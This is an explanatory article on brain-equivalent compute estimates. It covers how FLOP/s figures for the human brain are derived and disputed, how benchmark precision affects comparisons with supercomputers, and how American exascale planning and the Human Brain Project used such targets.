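# Brain-equivalent compute estimates as targets for AI and supercomputing, and how they affect forecasts

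## What does it mean to say that a computer matches the brain?

A brain-equivalent compute estimate, or brain figure for short, is an estimate of how fast a computer must calculate to do what a human brain does. Researchers have published them since the 1980s. They usually count something in the brain, such as its synapses (the junctions where nerve cells signal to one another), and convert the count into operations per second. The best-known result is one exaflop, a billion billion operations per second, though published figures differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. Supercomputing programmes and AI companies have used brain figures as milestones, and forecasters have used them to guess when AI will equal human ability.

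Comparing a computer with an estimate of the brain's computing power requires deciding how to measure the computer's speed and what task it should perform.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed, while FLOP without the "/s" measures the amount of work done, which grows for as long as the machine runs. The difference is like that between a heater's power and the energy it uses. OpenAI made the same comparison when it reported the work behind well-known AI systems in "petaflop/s-days". AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* explains that one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day of 86,400 seconds,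 or about 10^20 operations.

A teraflop is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the V100, an Nvidia chip popular for AI work at the time, at about 10^14 FLOP/s. Supercomputers passed one petaflop in 2008 and one exaflop in 2022.

### Precision, and the two ranks of LineShine

LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, ranked first in the June 2026 list of supercomputers (TOP500, 2026), at 2,198.40 petaflop/s, or about 2.2 exaflop/s. That speed comes from High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test program that solves a large system of linear equations. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n cubed operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. HPL's rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

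A computer keeps about sixteen decimal digits of a number stored in 64 bits, but only about three of one stored in 16 bits. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so the same amount of silicon can perform many more operations per second. According to *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025), simulations in physics, chemistry and biology mostly need 64 bits, whereas machine learning gets adequate results with 32 bits and, increasingly, with fewer.

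HPL-MxP, the benchmark that Dongarra and Luszczek describe, is meant to measure both kinds of ability at once. The machine does most of the work of solving the linear equations in low precision, typically 16-bit, which yields a rough solution. It then corrects that solution repeatedly until the answer is as accurate as one from HPL. The score is the number of operations that HPL would have counted, divided by the total time. Dongarra and Luszczek warn that such scores, though they look like speeds in exaflops, are "not the traditional flop/s", since the operations behind them differ from one stage to the next.

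LineShine ranked only fourth on this test, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The table compares it with the three American machines that scored higher. The last column gives scores on another test, HPCG, which imitates programs that spend much of their time fetching data.

| Machine | HPL, 64-bit (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP, mixed precision (exaflop/s) | Gain from lower precision | HPCG (petaflop/s) |
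|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times | 22.00 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times | 17.41 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times | 14.05 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times | 5.61 |

The drop is mostly due to hardware. LineShine runs only on general-purpose processors (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026), so it lacks the accelerator chips that make low-precision arithmetic so fast on the other three. Experts therefore told Reuters that first place on the list did not give China the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

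Low-precision scores also need care. Lockwood points out in *HPL MxP* that halving the number of bits in the main step roughly doubles a machine's HPL-MxP score, although the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. The organisers set a minimum of 16 bits after 8-bit entries began to upset the rankings. Outside the benchmarks, there is no common rule for measuring performance. A Chinese official gave the country's "intelligent computing capacity" as 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, which officials measured differently from TOP500, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). That number therefore should not be divided by the 19.57 exaflops that all 500 machines on the November 2026 list together reach in 64-bit arithmetic.

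Whether a computer matches the brain can depend on the arithmetic used to measure the computer. A popular figure for the brain is one exaflop. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the TOP500 list in 2020, manages slightly over 0.4 exaflops on HPL, but Dongarra and Luszczek credit it with a full exaflop's worth of operations on the mixed-precision test. It therefore reaches the brain figure on one test and falls short by more than half on the other, and nothing about the brain determines which test to use. Carlsmith says explicitly that his estimates do not assume that the brain performs anything resembling a FLOP. It would be sensible to choose the arithmetic by the task, with low precision for running an AI system and probably 64-bit for simulating biology in detail.

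### Simulating, running and training

What is the job, then? People use brain figures to answer three different questions, and the answers can lie very far apart.

**Simulating a brain**, which researchers call brain emulation, means reproducing its parts in software and letting them interact. The computing speed required depends on how much detail the modeller thinks necessary. Treating each nerve cell as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires takes much less computation than following the chemistry inside it, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of that chemistry matters.

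**Running a system as able as a brain** is a looser requirement, because the system can work in any way that gets the tasks done. For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith looked for a computing speed sufficient for any cognitive task a human brain can do. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and refereeing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. He leaves aside whether such a system would be conscious.

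Carlsmith explains the limits of this approach with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge out of bricks and you know of only one existing bridge. If it is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough, though a cleverer design might use far fewer. If it is made of steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it makes little sense until you say what the new bridge must have in common with the old one. The brain is like the steel bridge, so Carlsmith avoids claiming that any number of FLOP/s is *the* equivalent of a brain and asks only how many would be enough.

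Developers produce a modern AI system by **training** it, which means running it on many examples and adjusting it after each batch. Training is measured by the total computation it takes, in FLOP, which can be far more than the computation needed to use the finished system. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that sorts images into categories. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

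A ratio of that size follows from how the network was trained. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculates that the developers showed it 1.2 million images 128 times over, and that each showing took about three times as much computation as a plain classification, because the program also had to work out how to adjust itself. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 460 million, which becomes a billion when Carlsmith rounds to powers of ten. OpenAI claims its calculation is accurate only to within a factor of two or three. A chip that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s would classify an image in a ten-thousandth of a second, but would need more than a day to train the network.

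The ratio of a billion depends on how much data the developers use and on what counts as a single use. It would be much smaller for a machine that had to run for a week on a referee's report than for one that briefly processes a photograph. Even so, the example shows that having a computer as fast as a brain figure is not enough to create a human-level system. The computer's owner could at best run one that somebody had already trained. Estimating a training budget from a brain figure requires a further model, such as the one Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built in her Bio Anchors report, which used his estimates as an input.

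### What speed leaves out

Even running a finished system requires other resources besides FLOP/s, and the last column of the table shows how much can depend on them. LineShine also leads the world on HPCG, but its score there is 22 petaflop/s, a hundredth of its HPL score. If a computer cannot hold the information it needs or move it quickly enough, its arithmetic units sit idle. As Carlsmith understands it, FLOP/s is often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

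Matching the brain also takes the right software, in which Carlsmith includes whatever a system has learnt in training. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. As of 2020, nobody had turned that map into a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Training can produce software that no one knows how to write by hand, but it needs data as well as computation. ResNet learnt from 1.2 million images, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself to generate its data.

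Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and the other resources are adequate, and asks how much speed is then enough. This is a reasonable way to isolate one quantity, but it means, as he says, that his estimates don't show which actual computers would be sufficient.

### Hardware parity and the two kinds of anchor

Forecasters who start from a brain figure usually look for the point of hardware parity, when a machine of a stated price reaches that figure. The price matters as much as the speed, since a government can afford a machine decades before a household can. The choice of brain figure matters as much. Carlsmith gives the V100's price in 2020 as roughly $10,000. At that price, counting only the chips, reaching a brain figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would have cost about $100,000, and reaching 10^18 FLOP/s about $100 million. A claim that parity has arrived is therefore hard to interpret unless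 it includes the brain figure, the price and the arithmetic.

Writers on this subject use "anchor" in two senses. In a forecasting model, an anchor is a reference quantity. A biological anchor, for instance, is a number taken from brains or evolution that a forecaster uses to estimate how much training a human-level system would need. Because the number is explicit, anyone who doubts it can substitute another and see how the forecast changes. In psychology, anchoring is a bias in which people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just considered, whether or not it is relevant. Someone who has just read that the brain runs at one exaflop may assume, without any argument, that a human-level AI system needs about the same, and may not notice having done so. A brain figure can be an anchor in both senses at once. A forecaster who uses it openly in a model can still be swayed by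 it elsewhere, for example when deciding which other inputs look reasonable.

Estimates of the brain's computing power have had two main uses. Builders of supercomputers and AI hardware have used them as speed targets and announced when they reached them. Forecasters have combined them with trends in the price of computing, and later with estimates of training cost, to predict when human-level AI will arrive. A benchmark can show whether a machine has reached one exaflop, but a forecast based on that figure also depends on whether it is the right estimate for the brain.

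## Where does the exaflop figure come from, and how firm is it?

Most estimates of brain-equivalent compute come from multiplying the number of synapses by the number of signals each one receives per second, and by the number of operations a computer needs to reproduce each signal's effect. Researchers know the number of synapses to within about a factor of ten. They disagree more about the signal rate, and the number of operations depends on what the modeller leaves out.

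The signals are electrical pulses called spikes. When a neuron (nerve cell) fires, a spike travels down a branching fibre to the synapses, where it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The simplest computer model represents this with a single operation, adding a number for the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total.

The table works through the multiplication with inputs that a careful person could defend.

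| Choice | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Every input in the middle | 3 × 10^14 | 1 | 10 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Every input high | 10^15 | 10 | 100 | 10^18 |

An exaflop does appear, but only when all three inputs are at the top of their ranges. The lowest result is 100,000 times smaller.

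The assumed firing rate alone can change the estimate a lot. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, finds 0.1 to 1 spikes per second most plausible and notes that many other estimates assume more. NIST, the US government's standards institute, puts the average neuron closer to 50 spikes per second, which would raise the last row of the table to 5 exaflops. A rate taken from busy neurons would be too high, because an average for the whole brain has to include neurons that hardly ever fire.

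The number of operations per signal is mostly a modeling choice, and it also depends on how the program runs. A program can update a synapse only when a spike arrives, or it can update every synapse at fixed intervals. Updating 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second, at one operation each, takes 10^18 FLOP/s. If the average synapse receives one spike per second, 999 of every 1,000 updates are to synapses where no spike has arrived. Carlsmith lists counting by time-steps among the reasons an estimate might exceed 10^17 FLOP/s. The choice of update method can therefore raise an estimate to an exaflop without any change in assumptions about neurons.

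### Which details matter

Carlsmith calls this kind of estimate the mechanistic method, and gives it more weight than the other three he considered. He leaves out most of the brain's chemistry because, he argues, a process inside a cell can affect what the brain achieves only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can skip or summarise the rest, and a computer that runs such a model for every relevant cell should match the brain's abilities.

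For ordinary spiking, Carlsmith's inputs give 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals at synapses per second. At 1 to 100 operations per arrival, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The computer also has to work out whether each neuron fires. Using the same range for this step allows 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons. A million is enough to run a version of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents behind a spike. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

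The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly how experience changes the brain. But many of the changes happen slowly, so a computer might need to compute them less often than spikes, and Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers learning too. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that spread more widely, local electric fields and cells other than neurons. His best guess is that these matter to the brain's abilities but add little to the compute required, because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary spiking.

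The estimate of 10^17 could be too low for several reasons. The exact timing of spikes may carry information that a coarse model loses, and dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, may do more processing of their own than he allows. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues described a deep neural network, a program of many layers of simple units trained on examples, that imitates a single neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain might take about 10^21 FLOP/s. But this only shows that so much computation is enough, since a smaller network might imitate the neuron just as well.

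There are also reasons to go below 10^13. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a model might be able to treat whole groups of them as one unit. The brain had to fit inside a skull, grow from a genome and run on little energy, and it could not be redesigned from scratch as it evolved. An engineer without these limits might do the same work with less computation. Carlsmith also points out that the mechanistic method can overestimate the speed of a manufactured computer, which suggests it might overestimate the brain's too.

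He finds the reasons for lower numbers stronger than the reasons for higher ones, but admits that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is necessary. Some of the more than 30 experts he consulted found the range reasonable and others didn't, and he warns that the way he found them may have favoured people inclined towards low figures. Neuroscientists also can't reliably measure how a neuron converts its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally. The range is therefore an informed guess that better measurements could change.

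### Scaling up from the eye

What Carlsmith calls the functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation the computer uses to the whole brain, without counting synapses. He starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, and the visual cortex, which processes the retina's signals. The last row of the table is calculated from his inputs, before the corrections he thinks it needs.

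| Starting point | FLOP/s for that part | Scaling factor | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina as a detector of edges and motion | 10^9 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina as modelled by deep neural networks | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex as an image classifier | 10^10 | 10 to 100 | 10^11 to 10^12 |

The two retina estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000. The lower one comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used it in his forecasts. It assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, but a real retina also anticipates movement, adapts to the light and signals when something expected fails to appear. The higher one comes from neural networks that predict when the retina's output cells will fire. These networks outperform various other models on natural images, but nobody has shown that the retina's work requires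 that much computation, and Carlsmith is unsure how much computation they would need for the million or so output cells of a real retina.

The scaling factor adds another thousandfold uncertainty, because the retina's share of the brain depends on whether you compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience. Together, the two starting points give estimates from 10^12 to 10^20.

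For the visual cortex, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10^9 operations per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, which gives 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. This estimate is too low, by an unknown amount, because the visual cortex also takes part in learning, prediction and the control of movement, and because the classifiers of 2020 sorted pictures into only 1,000 categories and made mistakes that no person would. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low.

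The researcher K. Eric Drexler compared several narrow AI tasks with similar tasks in the brain and also reached an estimate below an exaflop. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of published estimates, he concluded that machines with a petaflop exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. His comparisons have the same weakness as the one based on the picture classifier, because a program that matches the brain on a narrow task may do only a fraction of what the relevant brain tissue does.

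### What 20 watts allow

Physics limits how much computing the brain can do with the energy it uses. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the limit at 3.48 × 10^20 bits per joule at 27°C. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

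That limit applies to the brain, and a computer that imitates the brain might need more. A splash in a glass of water uses hardly any energy, yet simulating it accurately takes a huge number of operations. If the brain uses its physics to compute in a similar way, a digital computer could need more FLOP than the number of bits the brain can erase. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. This is partly because various experts he spoke to were confident about arguments of this kind, not all of which depend on Landauer's principle.

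An exaflop is several thousand times below this ceiling, and so is almost every other figure proposed for matching the brain's abilities. The limit method can therefore rule out extreme estimates but can't show which of the rest is right.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

A computer also has to move information, and the brain's communication is easier to count than its arithmetic. Carlsmith only briefly discusses estimates based on communication and did not check them. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives a worked example.

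The TEPS (traversed edges per second) benchmark measures how many links a computer can follow per second in a large random network of points. The computer starts at one point and follows links to its neighbours, then to their neighbours. This takes very little arithmetic, so the score mostly reflects how fast the machine can fetch and send data. The brain is also a network, with neurons as points and synapses as links, and each spike that reaches a synapse can count as one link followed.

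AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, the best computer on the benchmark in November 2014, scored just under 2.4 × 10^13, near the bottom of the brain's range. The comparison assumes that following a link does the same job as delivering a spike. It also ignores differences in the shape of the networks. Each point in the benchmark has about 32 links, while a neuron has several thousand, but AI Impacts expects that to make little difference.

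To convert its estimate of the brain's communication into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they typically followed 1.9 billion links per second for every trillion FLOP/s. If the same ratio holds in the brain, its communication corresponds to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s deserves some suspicion. At 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, the machines could do about 500 floating-point operations for every link they followed. The conversion therefore credits the brain with about 500 operations per signal, five times Carlsmith's maximum, because of how supercomputers are built rather than how neurons work. If manufacturers doubled each machine's arithmetic speed without changing its communication speed, the same calculation would double the brain's estimated FLOP/s. AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether brains and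 computers have similar ratios. Its TEPS range is a useful count of signals, but converting it to FLOP/s adds little information about the brain.

### Where this leaves an exaflop

After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are the personal judgments of a philosopher by training, who describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. An exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s) is a thousand times the first figure and a thousandth of the second.

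In his appendix, he defends his refusal to name an equivalent. He sorts the possible meanings of "FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups and argues that each has its own problems.

Sharma needed a single number to convert computing power into "brain-equivalents" and chose 10^16. He says there is "no canonical answer" to how much computation a brain does, and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses leads to the low end, while adding the processing in dendrites, and then the slower chemical signalling, raises the total. He treats 10^16 as a rough estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so even the high end, 10^17, is only a tenth of an exaflop.

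### A 2025 estimate that exceeds an exaflop

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives higher figures. It models the brain as a collection of "neural spheres", clusters of neurons arranged to use as little energy as possible, and calculates the brain's computing power in two ways.

In one calculation, Ma and Guo multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike (roughly one for each synapse feeding the neuron) and 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. This gives 86 petaflops to 1.72 exaflops. The firing rate is a theoretical maximum, which assumes that every neuron in the brain fires again as soon as it can, about half a millisecond to a millisecond after its last spike. Even the fastest cluster in their own simulations fired only about 340 times a second. With Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and everything else unchanged,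 the result falls below a petaflop, to between 9 × 10^12 and 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

The other calculation starts from memory capacity and gives 6.24 exaflops. Ma and Guo estimate that the brain can store 7.48 exabytes, assume that it processes all of this every 50 milliseconds, and count one operation for every three 64-bit numbers handled. The storage estimate assumes that a neuron can distinguish moments one Planck time apart, a limit from fundamental physics of about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, although a spike lasts on the order of a millisecond. It also assumes that clusters of neurons nest inside larger clusters, which multiplies the number of patterns they can hold. Without the nesting, the storage estimate drops to 8.24 petabytes, and the same formula gives about 7 petaflops.

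As a check, they apply Landauer's principle. At 128 bits per operation, 6.24 exaflops would need at least 2.37 watts, and they estimate that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication. They take how close these numbers are as support for their model, but the support is weak because staying within a physical limit shows only that a figure is possible. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would also pass the check, with a minimum power of less than a thousandth of a watt.

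In their check, the energy ceiling depends heavily on the assumed power and number of bits per operation. With 3 watts and 128 bits, the brain could do at most about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. With 20 watts and one bit, the limit is nearly a thousand times higher.

### What it costs to emulate a brain

All of these estimates concern what the brain can do or how much processing goes on inside it. The best-known source for 10^18, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), instead estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain. An emulation copies the brain only down to "a chosen level of biophysical detail", as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) put it in their review of the field's progress since 2008.

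A later model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2008 report, estimates the compute needed to simulate a brain at a given level of detail. The modeller first chooses the level, which determines whether the simulation has to track neurons, synapses or molecules. The modeller then estimates how many of these there are and how much compute each one needs, which gives the total.

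Sandberg and Bostrom held a workshop at which participants judged three levels most plausible:

| Level of detail | What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | neurons, their connections and when they fire | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | also the electrical state of the cells' membranes | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | also the concentrations of chemicals in the brain | 10^25 |

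The compute estimates differ by a factor of ten million. The gap comes from disagreement about which parts of the brain's biology a copy can leave out, so counting synapses more accurately would not narrow it. Anyone who believes the chemistry matters has to multiply the exaflop figure by ten million. A system that only has to be as capable as a person may need less than an exaflop.

Emulating a system can also take far more computation than the system itself performs. A program that simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator might do billions of operations a second to add two numbers, while the calculator itself does far fewer. Similarly, if Sandberg and Bostrom are right about the spiking level, and a copy at that level would behave like the original, then 10^18 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, but it doesn't follow that the brain itself performs 10^18 operations a second.

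### How the brain became an exaflop machine

Popular accounts often drop that distinction. In NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, Advait Madhavan, who designs energy-saving circuits at the agency, writes that the human brain "can perform the equivalent of an exaflop" on just 20 watts. He adds that the Frontier supercomputer needs 20 megawatts, a million times as much power, to reach the same speed.

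The article gives no source for the exaflop. When a reader asked in the comments what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, Madhavan pointed to an appendix of Sandberg and Bostrom's report that lists other researchers' estimates. He said they were all in the "10^15 to 10^18 ballpark", called the calculations back of the envelope, and said that each input could change by an order of magnitude or so. The exaflop (10^18) in the article's opening lines is therefore the top of Madhavan's range, which those lines omit.

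The list also varies more than he suggests. AI Impacts, which reproduces it, reports that estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities run from 10^12 to 10^28. The 10^28 appears to come from the appendix, since Sandberg and Bostrom's own three levels stop at 10^25 and the other estimates that AI Impacts describes are far lower. AI Impacts adds that some entries do not look credible, and that it has not reviewed the literature substantially since 2015.

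In Madhavan's comparison with the Frontier supercomputer, the brain is a million times more efficient if it runs at 10^18 operations a second, but only a thousand times more efficient if it runs at 10^15, which he also counts as within the ballpark. At the lower figure, a 20-watt brain would be almost level with Nvidia's B200 chip in low-precision arithmetic. The brain would manage 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, and Sharma lists the chip at about 4 × 10^13 in 4-bit arithmetic. The chip's figure is a manufacturer's peak, and Sharma assumes that real AI workloads get about 10^12. Even so, the brain's efficiency advantage depends on the same uncertain number as its speed, and quoting an exaflop makes that advantage as large as Madhavan's range allows.

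The claim has also spread through a popular online encyclopaedia, whose entry on exascale computing states that exascale machines reach the brain's estimated processing power at the neural level. The entry cites AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, whose first sentence gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 for a spiking neural network, which the page labels "emulation only", fits the encyclopaedia's wording best of the estimates listed there. The phrase "at the neural level" is probably a remnant of that label.

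Writers have taken different numbers from the same report. Sharma cites it, together with a later paper, for a range of 10^15 to 10^17. Madhavan cites it for 10^15 to 10^18 and gives the maximum first. The encyclopaedia, which cites the report through AI Impacts, gives only 10^18.

The encyclopaedia entry very probably mistakes the computing speed needed to emulate a brain for the brain's own speed. Madhavan's case is less clear, because the appendix he named collects estimates made in different ways, and his exaflop could have come from any of the higher ones. But he too presented a disputed estimate as something that the brain "can perform". It would be more accurate to say that an exaflop computer may be fast enough to emulate a human brain at the level of spiking neurons, if a rough calculation from 2008 is correct and if somebody can write the software.

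## How have supercomputing programmes used the brain as a target?

The brain had little influence on the American exaflop target, which planners chose because it was a thousand times faster than a petaflop. It had more influence in Europe, where the Human Brain Project wanted an exascale computer (one that reaches an exaflop) to simulate the brain. Researchers elsewhere have since simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but those networks can't do what a brain does.

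### Why American planners wanted an exaflop

In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked a group of engineers what technology they would need by 2015 to build a computer that runs at one exaflop. Their leader, Peter Kogge, recalled in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that the previous thousandfold advance, from teraflops to petaflops, had taken twice as long as the 2015 date allowed.

Sterling and Kogge (2008), in *An Overview of Exascale Architecture Challenges*, define exascale as a thousand times the capability of petascale. They use the term for more than an exaflop machine in a data centre, since the same advance should also put a petaflop in a single rack and a teraflop in a cube small enough to build into other equipment. They wanted computers of every size to improve by the same ratio, whereas someone trying to match the brain would have started from one fixed speed.

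The US Department of Energy, which runs many of the country's largest computers, wanted exascale speed for its scientific work. According to slides from the Exascale Initiative Steering Committee, the department held public meetings in 2007, then a series of workshops to choose the applications. The first four workshops covered climate science, high-energy physics, nuclear physics and fusion. It held another in December 2009 to identify obstacles to building exascale computers by 2018 for what the department's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* calls "next-generation scientific and engineering applications".

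The exaflop target probably matches Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for emulating a brain by coincidence. An exaflop was the next step in a series of thousandfold advances, and the brain figure is a rough estimate rounded to a power of ten. DARPA had asked its question a year before that estimate was published. The department also had plenty of uses for an exaflop besides brain simulation, though someone may well have proposed that along the way.

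The other requirements in *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* were a price below $200 million, power consumption below 20 megawatts and delivery in 2018. Designers could choose everything else. The first exascale machine, Frontier, did not reach the TOP500 list until 2022. NIST's Madhavan later compared Frontier with the brain while explaining brain-inspired circuits to the public, but the comparison does not appear to have influenced the choice of target speed.

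### The Human Brain Project's plan

The neuroscientist Henry Markram wanted to combine what biologists know about the brain into a single simulation. In an early leaflet, the Human Brain Project, which he led, promised an exascale supercomputer and models of human brains "at all levels of organization, from genes to cognition and behavior". In *Scientific American*, Markram (2012) suggested that by 2020 digital brains might represent the inner workings of a single cell or even the whole brain.

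The European Commission selected the Human Brain Project in January 2013 for up to €1 billion in funding. Part of the project would go towards an exaflop machine to run the brain model, according to insideHPC's *Europeans to Fund Billion-euro Human Brain Project* (2013). Simulating a brain was the stated reason for building this computer, unlike in the American plans.

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany was to host the Human Brain Project's supercomputer. In *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing*, Mohr describes the centre's plan to install a machine of about 50 petaflops between 2016 and 2018 and an exascale one later. He expected full brain simulations to need exascale computers, which most suppliers planned to offer in about 2021 or 2022. When the project began in October 2013, AIwire (2013) reported that simulating brain activity in real time would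 take a computer ten times as powerful as Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest. The project's participants thought existing machines would be enough for a "first draft".

Mohr doesn't derive the exaflop from a count of neurons or synapses. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, that speed would be enough only for a network of spiking neurons. A project that meant to start from the genes would therefore have had to run its most detailed models extremely slowly or simulate only small pieces of tissue.

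Mohr also admitted that exascale computers would arrive "sooner or later without any HBP intervention". He doubted that they would suit neuroscientists, who needed far more memory and the ability to view and analyse a simulation while it ran. As an example of the amount of data involved, he cited a digital image of a mouse brain that takes up 8 terabytes. A human brain at similar resolution would take about 21,000 terabytes. The brain was therefore a design requirement, but it mattered more for the machine's memory and software than for its speed.

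### The revolt and the change of aims

In July 2014, 154 researchers sent the Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project. About 750 people had signed by early September. The dispute began over funding for cognitive scientists, who study thought and behaviour, but the signatories also found the whole approach too narrow. They wanted the Commission to spend the money on neuroscience more broadly.

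Two researchers raised objections that a faster computer would not have resolved. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of a large-scale brain simulation radically premature. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the project's scientists had "no clue how to get a large system like that to learn".

The project replied that cognitive research would grow once its computing platforms were in place. It described simulating the human brain as "a vision, a target", and expected the benefits to come from the technology developed along the way. This is a fair defence of an ambitious goal, but it also means the project could succeed without ever simulating a brain.

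EPFL, the Swiss technical university that coordinated the Human Brain Project, called a simulation on the scale of the human brain the project's "ultimate goal" in *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One*. In 2015, after a review, a board of 22 members replaced the three-person executive committee that Markram had led. The project's account of 2016 to 2018, in CORDIS's *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 1*, emphasises a platform to help researchers around the world collect and analyse brain data. Emulating the brain's "computational capabilities" remained among the project's aims.

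The project ended in September 2023 without producing the human-scale simulation, when Jülich was still waiting for an exascale computer. Its planned cost was about €1 billion, half from the Commission and most of the rest from national, public and private organisations. A 2023 headline in *Nature* put Europe's spending at €600 million.

The Human Brain Project left behind EBRAINS, a shared collection of brain atlases, data and software. It also supported NEST, a program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, which is now part of a standard test suite for computer processors. Markus Diesmann, who directs one of the Jülich institutes behind NEST, says in EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* that the program would not be where it is today without support from the project and its successors.

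Another result is a model of one human hemisphere's cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. According to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*, it has 3.5 million neurons and over 42 billion synapses. A real hemisphere has roughly eight billion cortical neurons, so the model includes about one neuron in every 2,300. These are useful tools, but much less than Markram promised. When a journalist contacted people about the project in 2019, they struggled to name a major contribution it had made.

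Jülich now has its exascale machine, JUPITER, which Tom's Hardware lists at 1.0 exaflop/s. One of the brain projects running on it analyses images instead of simulating neurons. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes this project, which trained an AI model called CytoNet to relate the structure of individual cells to the brain's larger organisation. The training took under five days and used data from 21 post-mortem brains. Katrin Amunts, formerly the Human Brain Project's scientific director, and the computer scientist Christian Schiffer lead the work.

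### Simulations as large as a brain

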